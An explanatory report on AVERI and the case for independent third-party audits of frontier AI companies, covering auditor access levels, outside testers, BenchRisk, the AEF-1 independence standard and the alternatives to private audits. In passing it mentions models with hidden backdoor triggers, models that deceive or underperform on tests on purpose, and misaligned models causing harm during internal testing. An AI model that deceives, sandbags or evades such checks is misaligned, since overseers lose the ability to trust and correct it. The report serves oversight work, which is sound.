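# AVERI and the Case for Independent Safety Audits of Frontier AI Companies

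## What is a frontier AI audit, and who checked AI companies' safety claims before 2026?

A frontier AI audit is a check on the safety and security of the most capable AI systems, and of the companies that build them, by outsiders with access to non-public information. This definition comes from *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), which was published in January 2026 with the launch of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a US nonprofit. AVERI's founder, Miles Brundage, used to work on policy at OpenAI and wants such audits to become universal. The paper itself states that nothing yet fully met its definition. Some outside testing already took place, mostly on the developers' terms, and the paper's proposal is largely a reaction to the limits of that testing.

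The founding paper defines *frontier AI* as general-purpose AI whose performance on a broad set of capability tests is at most a year behind the best. A frontier AI developer is a company that trains such a system from scratch or significantly extends an existing one, for instance by training it further or connecting it to new tools. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are developers in this sense, but a bank that uses one of their models in its customer-service chat is not. The paper deals mainly with closed-weight models, whose developers do not release the weights (the numbers set during training).

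The one-year cutoff is rough, as its proposers admit. When benchmark scores rise slowly, a year of progress covers a narrow range of scores, and few systems fall within it. The definition could also miss a system trained on specialised data that is dangerous but scores poorly on general tests. Regulators have more often used computing power, which is easier to administer but has also become a less reliable proxy. Early rules were based on the computing power used in pre-training, the first stage of training. Developers have since drawn more of their gains from later stages, and from letting a finished model compute for longer before it answers.

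### What a safety claim looks like

Developers make many of their safety claims in system cards, the documents they publish with a model to report its tests and risks. For example, Anthropic states in its late 2025 card for Claude Opus 4.5 that the model does not cross a threshold the company calls AI R&D-4. A model crosses this threshold if it can do the whole job of an entry-level Anthropic researcher who works remotely. If a model crosses it, Anthropic's policy requires an argument that the model is aligned well enough (it behaves as people intend), or that monitoring is good enough, to keep the risk from misaligned goals acceptable.

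Anthropic had set benchmark scores below which it could easily rule the threshold out, but Opus 4.5 had roughly reached them. So the company also relied on general impressions of the model and on a survey of 18 employees, all heavy users of it. None believed it could fully automate a junior researcher's job. One internal team wrote up the tests, a second team criticised the write-up, and the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy made the decision. Outside testers and experts contributed to the wider process, but for this claim Anthropic relied mainly on its staff. The company was fairly candid about this, and conceded in the card that ruling out the threshold with confidence is getting harder.

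Outside readers can run the released model on public benchmarks, but these benchmarks are no longer enough to verify the claim. Readers can't question the 18 employees or find out whether people are comfortable telling their employer that its new product needs more safeguards. They also can't test the versions without safety training that Anthropic used in its own tests. The claim may well have been correct, but the card doesn't give outsiders a way to check it.

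The same difficulty arose with the next model, Opus 4.6. METR, a nonprofit evaluator, found in its 2026 *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* that Anthropic's matching claim about that model rested primarily on a survey of 16 staff.

Anthropic attracts this kind of criticism partly because it publishes enough detail for people to criticise. In *Claude Opus 4.5*, the blogger thezvi compared Anthropic's 150-page system card with Google's brief account of the tests on Gemini 3 Pro, and complained that both companies sometimes described a test but withheld the result. *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a 2026 comparison of three developers' cards by the Norwegian research laboratory Simula, found that outsiders could not reproduce several of Anthropic's strongest benchmark results because they depended on in-house test software, very large computing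 budgets or model settings unavailable to the public. The cards from OpenAI and Google had similar gaps.

### Verification, evaluation and audit

Brundage and colleagues distinguish several activities that people conflate in everyday speech. *Verification* means confirming whether a specific claim or property is true. *Evaluation* means measuring or analysing the properties of an AI system or the organisation that operates it. For the Opus 4.5 claim, verification might consist of checking that the survey took place, that the 18 answers match the company's account of them, and that no other answers were left out. Evaluation would mean giving the model a junior researcher's work and measuring how much of it the model could do. *Assessment* covers either or both, however informal.

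In an *audit*, which is narrower, a qualified party systematically examines an organisation's activities, records, technologies and claims so that others can be confident that its statements are accurate or that it meets a standard. In a *frontier AI audit*, the auditor must also be a third party with deep, secure access to non-public information, and must both verify the developer's claims and evaluate its systems and practices against relevant standards. If the auditor only verified claims, a company could pass by claiming only that it had thought about safety before a release.

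### Where the proposal came from

Brundage had been making a version of this argument since 2020, when he was at OpenAI and was one of five lead authors of a long report with contributors from universities, think tanks and rival companies. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2020) observes that AI companies had published plenty of ethics principles, but outsiders could not tell whether anybody followed them. It points out that airline passengers trust the technologies, norms, laws and institutions around an aircraft maker rather than the maker's publicity. The report urges AI developers to make *verifiable claims*, meaning falsifiable statements whose likelihood other people can judge from evidence and argument. Its ten recommendations for achieving this range from rewarding people who find safety flaws to precisely measuring the computing power behind a project.

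The 2020 report put third-party auditing first on its list. Auditors would get privileged and secured access to private information and check whether a developer's claims about safety, security, privacy and fairness were accurate. The report left almost everything else open, including whether the auditors would be a government-backed body, several public agencies or private expert firms, whether a licensing scheme was feasible, and who would pay. It recommended only a task force to research the options. The report also covered self-driving cars, medical systems and search engines, while the 2026 proposal covers far fewer companies and calls for much more access to each one.

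*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) examines how much an auditor needs to see to answer questions such as whether a model will help someone build a weapon. The paper adopted vocabulary from software testing that the field still uses.

- With **black-box access** the auditor can send the model prompts and read its outputs, and nothing more. A typical test is to rephrase the forbidden request in hundreds of ways and count how often the model complies.
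- **Gray-box access** opens some of the internals. The auditor might read the model's chain of thought, the intermediate reasoning it produces before an answer, and look there for knowledge that the final answer leaves out.
- **White-box access** opens all of them, weights included. Now the auditor can fine-tune the model, which means training it a little further, to find out whether a dangerous capability lies dormant behind its refusals.

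A fourth term, *outside-the-box access*, covers material about how the developer made and deployed the system, such as source code, training data and internal test results. Sources draw the boundaries between these categories differently. Casper and his co-authors count fine-tuning as white-box, while the founding paper lists custom fine-tuning under outside-the-box. Readers of an audit report therefore need more than a label such as "white-box" to know what the auditor could do.

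The argument against relying on black-box tests has three parts. First, a model accepts so many possible inputs that testers have to guess which ones matter, and they tend to miss rare failures, such as a hidden trigger that switches on bad behaviour. Second, testers can't separate the model from the filters around it, so they can't tell which of the two stopped a harmful answer. Third, a developer who knows the test questions can correct the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying flaw. White-box access helps most with the first problem, because auditors can compute gradients, which show how a small change in the input would change the output, and use them to search for failures automatically. Casper and colleagues add that developers could provide this access without handing over a copy of the model, through an interface that lets auditors run whatever procedures they like.

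*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) defends black-box testing, which works on any kind of model, carries less risk of leaks, and shows how the system would behave in use. It argues that black-box access should be the minimum every auditor gets. Casper and colleagues argue that this minimum is not enough, so the two papers contradict each other less than their titles suggest. They differ on where the burden of proof falls. The 2024 paper treats the need for stronger access as an open question to be settled context by context, while Casper and colleagues hold that anyone who wants a higher level of scrutiny should ask for more access as a matter of course.

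### Outside testing at the end of 2025

The founding paper surveys the field as it stood in December 2025, and it was tiny. Only a few hundred people, by the authors' estimate, worked full-time on outside safety testing of frontier AI. Some of the main bodies were nonprofits:

- **METR**, with somewhere between 21 and 50 staff, tests how well AI systems carry out long tasks on their own. METR has estimated "time horizons" for many Claude models, a measure of the length of software task that a model can complete.
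- **Apollo Research**, with 15 to 20 people, looks mainly for deception by AI models.
- **Transluce** puts its emphasis on white-box methods.

Other testers were government bodies. The **UK AI Security Institute** had more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year, and published more about its methods and findings than most government testers. The **US Center for AI Standards and Innovation** had much less money. Both tested models from Anthropic and OpenAI before release. The tests found safety problems that the developers fixed before releasing the models, which is the best evidence that outside testing was already useful.

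This survey's authors include Casper and staff of METR, Apollo Research and Transluce. Testers have an interest in asking for more access. Where the authors found no published source, they relied on their own experience, which readers can't check. But so much of the work is done under confidential contracts that few other people could have described it.

Outside testing was voluntary. OpenAI and Anthropic had continuing relationships with outside testers. Google DeepMind also used them but did not usually name them, while Meta, Mistral and xAI were less consistent. Brundage and colleagues knew of no outside testing of any Chinese system before its release. A separate private contract for each engagement set what the tester could examine and publish, and regulators and the public did not usually see the terms. Testers who wanted access to a company's next model had some reason to avoid embarrassing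 the company over the current one.

Most testers had only black-box access, often no better than an ordinary customer's. Even the deepest known pilots gave testers only limited internal documents, chains of thought, versions of a model without its safety training, private assurances from the company, and a single staff interview. Testers rarely got more than a few weeks and often got days, whereas certifying an aircraft takes months. Companies also severely limited the rate of queries, interface faults showed up only after hours of testing, and developers sometimes updated a model partway through, which invalidated earlier results.

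Developers kept changing their systems after a test, often without letting the testers examine them again, and nobody could say how long a finding stayed valid. Testers with non-public access mostly examined models, concentrating on whether they could help with biological, chemical, nuclear or cyber attacks and whether they tended to deceive. They seldom examined the company's own defences, such as whether it would notice a user who splits a harmful project into innocent-looking pieces and spreads them over several accounts. They confirmed specific claims even more rarely, partly because companies had made few claims specific enough to confirm.

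The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' own trade body, took a more relaxed view of the arrangement. *FMF Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025) states that outside assessments can complement a company's internal safety processes but cannot replace them. Brundage and his co-authors agree on that point. But the forum also recommends such assessments only "where appropriate", and under a voluntary system the developer decides when that is.

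There were some signs of progress by the end of 2025. OpenAI and Anthropic had tested each other's models. A group of evaluators had formed the AI Evaluator Forum in December and issued its first standard, AEF-1, on the terms for working with developers. OpenAI had let outsiders criticise drafts of its risk assessment for gpt-oss, a model whose weights it released, and METR had reviewed an Anthropic report on the risk of sabotage by its models. The founding paper counts METR's review among the first audits at the lowest of its four grades of assurance, which is slightly inconsistent with its statement that frontier AI auditing did not yet exist. Both reviews dealt with a company's reasoning about particular models. The paper reports finding no explicit outside assessment of any frontier developer's safety culture.

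## What is AVERI, who pays for it and what has it done?

AVERI is a small think tank that went public on 15 January 2026, together with the founding paper. Brundage writes in his newsletter post *The Launch of AVERI* that he had co-founded it the year before. He divides its work into three parts: describing what a good audit would look like, making such audits technically and economically feasible, and giving companies reasons to undergo them.

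Brundage spends much of the post addressing readers who disagree about how dangerous AI is. He argues that those who see AI as a normal technology, comparable to electricity or the internet, should still want outside checks, because whole industries grew up to make electrical goods safe and to protect card details online. Readers who think AI might kill everyone, he argues, have even more reason to want these checks.

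To illustrate the point, Brundage asked several AI systems to score technologies on how much outside scrutiny they receive. AI scored well below technologies that could endanger far fewer people in a single accident. Scrutiny of a technology usually rose either sharply after a deadly accident or slowly over decades. The scores are only chatbots' estimates, and Brundage warned readers not to take the details too seriously. A technology can get the top score only if governments approve it before deployment. He thinks this will rarely if ever be the right approach for AI, which helps to place AVERI politically.

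### Staff, board and advisers

Brundage is AVERI's executive director and a board member. At OpenAI he led the policy research and "AGI readiness" teams, according to *Miles Brundage*, a biography from IFP, a think tank where he is a fellow. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI with roughly human abilities in all areas. Lawfare's *Miles Brundage* gives his former title as senior advisor for AGI readiness. Earlier he worked at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and at ARPA-E, a research agency in the US Department of Energy. He spent seven years at OpenAI and left in October 2024, according to Fortune's report on AVERI's launch, *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* (Kahn, 2026). Brundage told Kahn that his time at OpenAI had shown him how much AI companies write their own rules.

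He had six colleagues at the launch: Sean McGregor, Carly Tryens, George Balston, Grace Werner, A. Feder Cooper and Stone Addington. The other board members were Max Henderson and Mike McCormick. AVERI's five advisers were Dean Ball, Bri Treece, Gillian Hadfield and the computer scientists David Duvenaud of the University of Toronto and José Hernández-Orallo of the University of Cambridge.

Patricia Paskov now leads a research stream with Brundage under AVERI's name at MATS, a programme that pairs new AI safety researchers with mentors.

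### Money

AVERI told Kahn that it had raised $7.5 million towards a goal of $13 million, which would pay for 14 staff and two years of operations. The full budget comes to about $464,000 per staff member per year, including costs other than salaries. That is far more than most think tanks spend, but AVERI needs people with both technical and governance skills, and AI companies make lucrative offers to the few who have them. At the planned rate of spending per person, $7.5 million would fund 14 staff for just under 14 months, or the seven it had at launch for a little over two years.

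The organisations that had funded AVERI by January were Halcyon Futures, Fathom, Coefficient Giving, the Good Forever Foundation, Sympatico Ventures and the AI Underwriting Company. Individual donors included Geoff Ralston, a former president of the startup incubator Y Combinator, and Craig Falls. Several current and former employees of frontier AI companies also donated, none of them executives. Brundage told Kahn that these employees "know where the bodies are buried" and would like more accountability.

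Brundage writes that no donor provides a majority of the funding. This describes the position at launch and isn't a stated rule for the future. Neither he nor Kahn breaks the total down by donor, so readers can't tell whether the largest gave a tenth of the money or nearly half. AVERI's annual tax returns will help only a little, since US charities of this type have to make them public but can leave out donors' names.

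AVERI takes no cash from frontier AI developers but accepts API credits, according to TBPN Digest's *Miles Brundage launches AVERI, an independent AI auditing institute* (2026), a summary of an interview Brundage gave on 28 January. Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Thinking Machines Lab offered it these credits, which allow free use of their models through the interface that programmers use. Credits are less of a worry than cash because they can't be spent on salaries, but a research group that tests models gets used to having them, and the companies could stop providing them. The ban on company cash also doesn't cover gifts from employees, who may own shares in the companies they work for.

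### Who gains if AVERI succeeds?

The AI Underwriting Company, which specialises in insurance for AI, is the donor with the most obvious commercial interest. When Kahn asked about insurers, Brundage brought up the donation himself and said the company sees auditing as a way to check compliance with the standards it is writing for AI systems.

That candid answer confirms that the donor has a stake in the outcome. If audits become normal, the company will learn more about the risks it insures, and its standards will become more valuable. An insurer pays when things go wrong, so the company has good reason to want auditors to find problems. It is more likely to be biased towards audits as the answer to AI risk, and towards the kind of audit that suits insurers, than towards lenient audits.

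Staff of some of AVERI's donors also co-wrote the founding paper, as did people from organisations that could one day carry out audits. The paper proposes greatly expanding an industry that would include several co-authors' employers. Their expertise is a good reason to include them, but readers should still read the paper as the work of people who already favoured audits, especially where it judges whether the benefits are worth the cost.

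AVERI's main safeguard is that it doesn't sell audits. "We're a think tank," Brundage told Kahn, adding that AVERI wasn't trying to win the Fortune 500 as customers. He expects existing accounting, assurance and testing firms, or new startups, to do the audits. AVERI therefore wouldn't profit directly from a law requiring audits, although such a law would probably increase its influence and appeal to donors.

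### A think tank with plans for pilot audits

Brundage writes in his post that AVERI isn't trying to be the auditor "exactly", but that it plans pilot audits with companies to show that a new kind of audit can work, which others could then repeat on a larger scale. Press coverage, however, has usually described AVERI as designing audits for others to perform. *Toward Consistent Auditing of AI*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, says that AVERI offers a blueprint but doesn't plan to perform audits.

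In *Illinois Lawmakers Just Passed America’s Strongest AI Safety Bill*, Scott Wisor of the Secure AI Project, a nonprofit that supports the Illinois bill, suggests that AI companies could turn to smaller research organisations, including AVERI, for audits. Even a few pilots would change AVERI's relations with the companies. As a think tank, AVERI can criticise OpenAI without its permission, but it needs OpenAI's permission to read internal documents for a pilot, and will need that permission again for the next one.

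AVERI's most prominent results so far are its founding paper and a tool called BenchRisk, the two pieces of recent work listed on its home page. Neither is a pilot audit. BenchRisk came out in October 2025, before AVERI's public launch.

Most of the planned work is turning the founding paper's general vision into rules an auditor could follow. Brundage gives examples of what is still undecided, such as when a company should tell auditors how it trained a model, whether those conversations should take place on the company's premises, and whether auditors should work on company-issued laptops so that the company's own security protects the information. The sample projects in MATS's *Patricia Paskov & Miles Brundage (AVERI)* include standards for access and conflicts of interest, the design of a body that would supervise AI auditors as the PCAOB supervises the auditors of listed companies, and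 possibly a regular report on the state of AI auditing.

Brundage wants insurers, investors and corporate customers to take audits into account. He also wants governments to require audits when they buy AI for uses such as health and defence, and to legally protect auditors whose findings companies don't want to hear. AVERI planned to follow US bills on the subject and how the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is applied.

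### BenchRisk: a benchmark for benchmarks

A *benchmark* is a standard set of test questions or tasks for AI models. Developers quote benchmark scores in system cards, and an auditor assessing a model's safety has to decide how far to trust them. *Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes* (McGregor, Lu and colleagues, 2025) introduced BenchRisk to help with that decision. McGregor works at AVERI, and most of the co-authors come from universities, companies or independent research.

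BenchRisk doesn't test any AI model. It asks how likely a benchmark is to mislead somebody who relies on it for a real decision, such as whether a model is safe enough for a hospital. McGregor and colleagues read the public documentation of 26 well-known benchmarks and listed the ways in which each could mislead. They ended up with 57 of these *failure modes* and 196 *mitigations*, which are things a benchmark's makers can do about them. The failure modes fall under five headings:

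- **Longevity**: whether scores will still mean something after developers have had time to prepare for the test.
- **Correctness**: whether the scores are free of bias, for instance in favour of a model that helped to write the questions.
- **Comprehensiveness**: whether the questions cover everything the benchmark is supposed to measure.
- **Consistency**: whether the results are stable or depend heavily on chance.
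- **Intelligibility**: whether users can understand what the scores mean.

The scoring follows a method that information-security specialists use for risks to computer systems.

1. Each failure mode gets a *severity* between 0 and 1, where values near 1 mean that it could make the benchmark useless.
2. Its *likelihood* starts at 1. In other words, BenchRisk assumes the worst until the benchmark's makers have done something about it.
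3. The risk is severity multiplied by likelihood.
4. Each mitigation reduces the likelihood, the severity or both by a set fraction. Mitigations stack, so two that each halve the likelihood bring it down to a quarter.
5. The benchmark earns points equal to the reduction in risk. If the severity is *s*, and a mitigation cuts likelihood by a fraction *a* and severity by a fraction *b*, the benchmark earns *s* − *s*(1 − *a*)(1 − *b*) points.
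6. The points under each heading are added up and converted to a scale on which 0 means that the makers have mitigated none of the known risk and 100 means all of it.

For example, developers can run a benchmark as often as they like and adjust their model until it does well. This failure mode has a severity of 0.8. AILuminate, a test of whether chatbots give unsafe answers, restricts on-demand evaluation, which cuts the likelihood from 1 to 0.3. The risk falls from 0.8 to 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24, so AILuminate gets 0.56 points. WinoGrande, a test of common-sense reasoning, gets no points because it has no such restriction.

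Benchmarks can have different good solutions to the same problem. AILuminate uses an AI model to judge whether responses are safe. A developer who obtained that judge could build it into a chatbot, block every response it rated unsafe and get a perfect safety score. AILuminate keeps the judge private and earns 0.7 points for that. WinoGrande publishes its answers but earns 0.8 because it marks responses against a fixed list, which no developer has a legitimate reason to build into a product.

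The table shows results for seven of the 26 benchmarks. ARC-AGI-Private contains abstract visual puzzles, BBQ tests for social bias, and RealToxicityPrompts tests whether a model produces abusive text. The other three test knowledge and reasoning.

| Benchmark | Longevity | Correctness | Comprehensiveness | Consistency | Intelligibility | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AILuminate | 75 | 77 | 51 | 81 | 86 | 74 |
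| ARC-AGI-Private | 52 | 76 | 44 | 62 | 69 | 61 |
| BBQ | 0 | 66 | 51 | 81 | 47 | 49 |
| GPQA | 5 | 70 | 42 | 36 | 60 | 43 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 11 | 41 | 52 | 37 | 61 | 40 |
| MMLU | 11 | 36 | 50 | 62 | 39 | 40 |
| RealToxicityPrompts | 0 | 12 | 59 | 20 | 35 | 25 |

Longevity was the most common weakness. Apart from AILuminate and ARC-AGI-Private, no benchmark scored above 28 for it, and six scored zero. Academic researchers publish their questions so that others can repeat their work, and developers can then train on those questions, deliberately or by accident. McGregor and colleagues therefore don't attribute the low scores to carelessness. Comprehensiveness was also poor. Sixteen benchmarks had done nothing about the risk of defining a task too broadly to cover it properly.

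These scores are inexact because they rely on expert estimates of the severities and of the mitigations' effects. To test how consistently people apply the method, five of the co-authors separately judged which of the 196 mitigations BBQ had in place. All five agreed on 117. Their Fleiss' kappa was 0.53, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The published scores should be somewhat more consistent, because two reviewers discussed each benchmark until they agreed.

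The paper also discloses a conflict of interest, because a BenchRisk author helped create AILuminate, the benchmark that came first. BBQ and MLC 0.5, which each had a BenchRisk author among their creators, finished well behind, so the method doesn't simply give high scores to its makers' work. But AILuminate was designed for business decisions, and BenchRisk measures how well a benchmark supports such decisions.

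Nobody has yet shown that a high BenchRisk score means fewer bad decisions. McGregor and colleagues checked whether models took longer to master benchmarks with good longevity scores. ARC-AGI-Private took the longest, but they had only seven benchmarks to compare and drew no conclusion.

McGregor and colleagues expect benchmark makers to score their own benchmarks in future, since they know details that outsiders don't, and they won't have to supply evidence. This is hard to reconcile with AVERI's objection to AI companies assessing themselves. Brundage envisions a better use, in which an auditor with access to a company's private tests would apply BenchRisk to them and publish a judgment of their quality. The questions would stay secret, which longevity requires, and the public would have more than the company's word that the tests are good.

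### The AI Evaluator Forum and its first standard

AVERI does some of its work on standards through the AI Evaluator Forum, which produced the AEF-1 standard, dated 4 December 2025. According to its *Governance* page, Transluce founded and chairs the Forum. AVERI was a founding member, and the Forum had twelve members by November 2026. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, a 2026 paper, lists AVERI's George Balston as one of AEF-1's authors. Brundage calls AEF-1 a "bronze standard" and wants a more detailed and ambitious "gold standard" for frontier AI audits.

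AEF-1 sets minimum conditions for calling an evaluation independent. The company that provides the AI system must not have organisational or financial control over the evaluator, and the evaluator must disclose potential conflicts of interest. A checklist covers specific conflicts, such as whether anyone working on the evaluation also works for the company or a direct competitor. An evaluator must also disclose any stake a competitor holds in it. Transluce, METR and the biosecurity group SecureBio were early adopters.

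A public dispute over the standard began in late 2026. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, Bak-Coleman (2026) argues that the Forum's members are not independent in a sense the public would recognise. He says that billionaires invest in AI companies and also fund charities, the charities set up evaluators, and staff move between the companies, charities and evaluators. He asks how people would feel about environmental inspectors with similar ties to BP and Shell.

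Bak-Coleman doesn't discuss AVERI by name, but part of his description fits it. Its director came from OpenAI, and its donors include charitable funders and employees of AI companies. One of his examples is Rajiv Dattani, a METR board member and its former chief operating officer, who was also a founding adviser to Transluce. Dattani co-founded the AI Underwriting Company, an AVERI donor. Bak-Coleman doesn't show that ties like these have changed the result of any evaluation. His argument is about whether the public has reason to trust the evaluators, and the ties matter to that question even if every evaluator is honest.

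People involved in the Forum replied by pointing him to AEF-1, which he then criticised as well. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, Bak-Coleman (2026) objects that its employment question covers only jobs held at the time of the evaluation. Scientific journals commonly ask about past ties too, and PNAS asks about the previous 48 months. When METR assessed Anthropic in autumn 2026, one evaluator was in talks with Anthropic about a job, yet METR could correctly answer "No" to the employment question. Bak-Coleman also names a METR contributor who had recently left OpenAI and worked on a report that covered OpenAI.

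The checklist has no specific question about job talks, which is a serious gap. The talks themselves are less damning for METR, since Bak-Coleman learned of them from METR's own disclosures. AEF-1 also requires evaluators to disclose relevant conflicts in general, and a conscientious evaluator would take that to include a possible job offer. But a less conscientious one could answer every specific question truthfully without mentioning it.

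Another objection is that AEF-1 bars the company under evaluation from controlling its evaluator but doesn't expressly bar the company's competitors from doing so. Bak-Coleman's example is Goodfire. Anthropic invested in it in 2025, and OpenAI announced it as an outside assessor in November 2026. He acknowledges that AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose the stake if Anthropic still holds it, and that nothing public shows Anthropic has any control over Goodfire.

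The Forum had by then called for stricter terms for *embedded evaluators*, outsiders who work inside a company. It published an open letter with more than 100 signatories in September 2026, after the heads of several AI companies spoke in favour of such evaluators. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) proposes that no frontier AI company should own or govern the evaluators, which would rule out control by a competitor too. It also says that evaluators should have no other significant business with such companies, and that no payment should depend on what they find.

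The signatories also want companies to bring in several evaluators with different expertise and give them the access that senior staff have for similar work. Evaluators should be able to talk to the board and publish their findings, with redactions only for specific reasons such as security and privacy. They should be protected from retaliatory lawsuits, and their funding should continue even if their conclusions are unflattering. Brundage, Dattani and the chief executive of Fathom, another AVERI donor, all signed in a personal capacity.

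The letter doesn't settle all of Bak-Coleman's objections. He worries that evaluators will go easy on a company so that it invites them back. Secure funding would reduce that pressure, but the company could still choose not to invite them back. He also objects that AEF-1 lets an evaluator's donors hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies. The letter calls for evaluators to disclose and mitigate conflicts of interest, but it has no specific rule about their donors' investments.

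## Why outside auditors, rather than company testing, public disclosure or government inspectors?

The founding paper's case for private audits works largely by elimination. Brundage and colleagues look at three simpler ways to find out whether an AI company is careful enough, and argue that none is sufficient alone. Their reasoning has four steps:

1. Companies are poor judges of their own safety, because they profit from a favourable verdict and tend to share the blind spots of whoever built the system.
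2. Publishing more information won't settle the matter, because some of the important details ought to stay secret and take an expert to interpret.
3. Government inspectors could see the secrets, but most governments can't hire enough experts or work fast enough to do everything.
4. Private experts should therefore carry out the audits, while governments set minimum standards for them and penalise negligent or misleading work.

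The argument for private auditors also depends on how well outside checks have worked in other industries, because ruling out the alternatives doesn't show that private auditors would do better.

### Company testing

A frontier AI company has to judge whether its model is safe while racing its rivals to release one. Brundage and colleagues describe pressure on safety teams to narrow their tests or approve a model early to meet a release date. They also describe how members of a close-knit team keep their doubts to themselves and talk each other out of warnings. Even a company with perfect motives would therefore have a reason to let outsiders assess its safety.

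Events in 2026 mostly support this. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) covers a report by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for tighter control of AI. The institute found that the largest companies had weakened key safety commitments while their models grew more powerful. Anthropic got the highest grade in its index, a C+, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C. The grades reflect the institute's priorities, but the weakened commitments matter even to readers who disagree with the grades. A company that writes its own safety policy can loosen it, and an auditor who checked only for compliance with that policy would still pass the company. This is why the founding paper calls for auditors to apply outside standards too.

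The summer's accidents, which no company wanted, were evidence of blind spots more than of bad motives. *It's Time to Regulate the AI Development Process* (MacCarthy and Beier, 2026) describes how AI companies' own badly designed tests led to cyberattacks on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for developers, and on government websites in Australia and the US. It also cites a report that companies were investigating tens of thousands of incidents.

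The models involved were still unreleased, so an outside test just before launch would have come too late. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, argues in Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) that a clever model with the wrong goals could do harm during training or internal tests. The founding paper had already recommended that audits cover systems used only internally.

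Self-assessment can sometimes work, though. In the EU, manufacturers of many products may declare their own compliance with safety rules. They must test against agreed standards, keep detailed technical files and accept legal responsibility if the product is unsafe. For high-risk products, an accredited outside body also reviews the design and runs tests. Brundage and colleagues include this system among their precedents, and it suggests that the case against self-assessment depends on how high the stakes are and whether anyone can punish a false declaration.

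Elon Musk has proposed that leading AI companies test each other's models before release (Rubio-Licht, 2026, *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve*). Rivals have the expertise and would be motivated to find faults. But they would also see each other's secrets, and they might be lenient with a company that would soon be testing their own models.

### Public disclosure

Some secrecy is justified. Publishing exactly how a model might help someone make a biological weapon would help people make one, and a full description of the model's safeguards would help people evade them. Brundage and colleagues expect non-public information to become more important, because companies may keep their most dangerous systems in-house, where the public can't test them. Models may also work in ways that are hard to infer from their answers, or do badly in tests on purpose.

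But according to the paper, legitimate secrecy explains only part of what companies leave out. For example, Google DeepMind usually doesn't name its outside testers, though it's hard to see what danger naming them would pose. More disclosure would be an easy improvement, and it would make audits more useful, since an auditor can't verify a claim the company never made.

New York City requires employers to publish audits of certain automated hiring tools, which makes it easier to test whether ordinary people can use technical disclosures. Researchers at Cornell University, the Data & Society Research Institute and Consumer Reports studied how the requirement worked for job applicants. According to Consumer Reports' *New Research*, applicants couldn't realistically find or use the audits and notices.

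This supports the founding paper's point about experts, but it also poses a problem for the paper's argument, because a published audit report is itself a disclosure. Few people will read the report on a chatbot before using it. Audits can help them only if somebody else reads the reports and acts on them, such as a regulator or a hospital deciding which model to buy.

### Government inspectors

Brundage and colleagues argue that most governments struggle to recruit and keep specialists, and to adapt to new kinds of model as quickly as private organisations can. This description fits the US better than Britain. At the end of 2025 the UK AI Security Institute's technical staff outnumbered the entire staff of METR and Apollo Research combined, so a government can evidently recruit specialists if it is willing to pay for them.

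Private testers have trouble keeping up too. Axios reports that a single "zero-day", a software flaw that its maker doesn't yet know about, can cost $50,000 to $100,000, and a tester would have to bid against the Russian and North Korean governments to buy one. Staffing is also difficult. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko, in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, that an audit team needs someone to match every role in the development team. Private firms can pay more than the civil service, but they still compete with the AI companies for the same people.

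The founding paper's better argument against relying on government is that it concentrates power. If one agency did all the inspecting, nobody else could notice its mistakes, and an administration could use inspections to punish a company it disliked. Spreading the work over several private auditors makes both problems less likely. The paper also cites polling in which Americans preferred independent experts to company self-assessment, and even to direct government testing. The polling is useful to anyone drafting a bill, but it isn't evidence that the experts would do a better job.

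Some critics argue instead that the government should respond to its lack of expertise by hiring experts. Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026), in *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*, want Congress to set up a new expert agency. They compare US technology policy to software that has been patched too many times. They say the government stretches laws written for other industries instead of passing laws suited to AI, and each workaround makes the next one harder. MacCarthy and Beier also want a public role, with policymakers overseeing the development of scientific protocols for AI research.

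Supporters of government testing can point to drug regulation. As Tech Policy Press' *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* notes, drug companies must run clinical trials under a framework set by the Food and Drug Administration. The company does the testing and a public agency judges the results, so private auditors have no central role. US law began to require approval before sale only after a medicine killed more than 100 people in 1937. Brundage thinks such approval will rarely suit AI, but the precedent shows that governments can build expertise in a difficult science when they decide to.

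Supporters of private auditors and supporters of government inspectors disagree less than they seem to. The founding paper proposes that governments set minimum requirements for auditors, accredit or supervise them, and enforce penalties. Governments would need their own experts to do any of this well, though fewer than if they inspected the companies themselves.

### What other industries show

Underwriters Laboratories (UL) is the most encouraging precedent. UL and similar bodies test tens of thousands of product types, from toys to electronics, and manufacturers put the UL mark on 22 billion products a year. Companies will pay for an outside test if customers, shops and insurers avoid goods without one. The growth of testing laboratories also suggests that enough demand can resolve a shortage of auditors.

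But the 22 billion figure measures how popular the mark is, not how many fires or injuries it has prevented. A developer may also change its model the week after it is tested, whereas a kettle stays the same. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that legal requirements were often needed to bring in every manufacturer. One of their co-authors works at UL Solutions, which may have made the comparison more attractive.

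The founding paper's most alarming example comes from aviation, which has an excellent safety record. The airline industry wanted safety rules early, because people wouldn't fly if they expected to crash. But US regulators gradually delegated more certification work to manufacturers. According to the paper, Boeing itself certified 96% of the parts of its 737 MAX. Some Boeing employees were supposed to represent the regulator's interests, but in internal surveys 39% reported undue pressure from management and 29% feared consequences if they raised safety concerns. Two 737 MAX crashes, in 2018 and 2019, killed 346 people.

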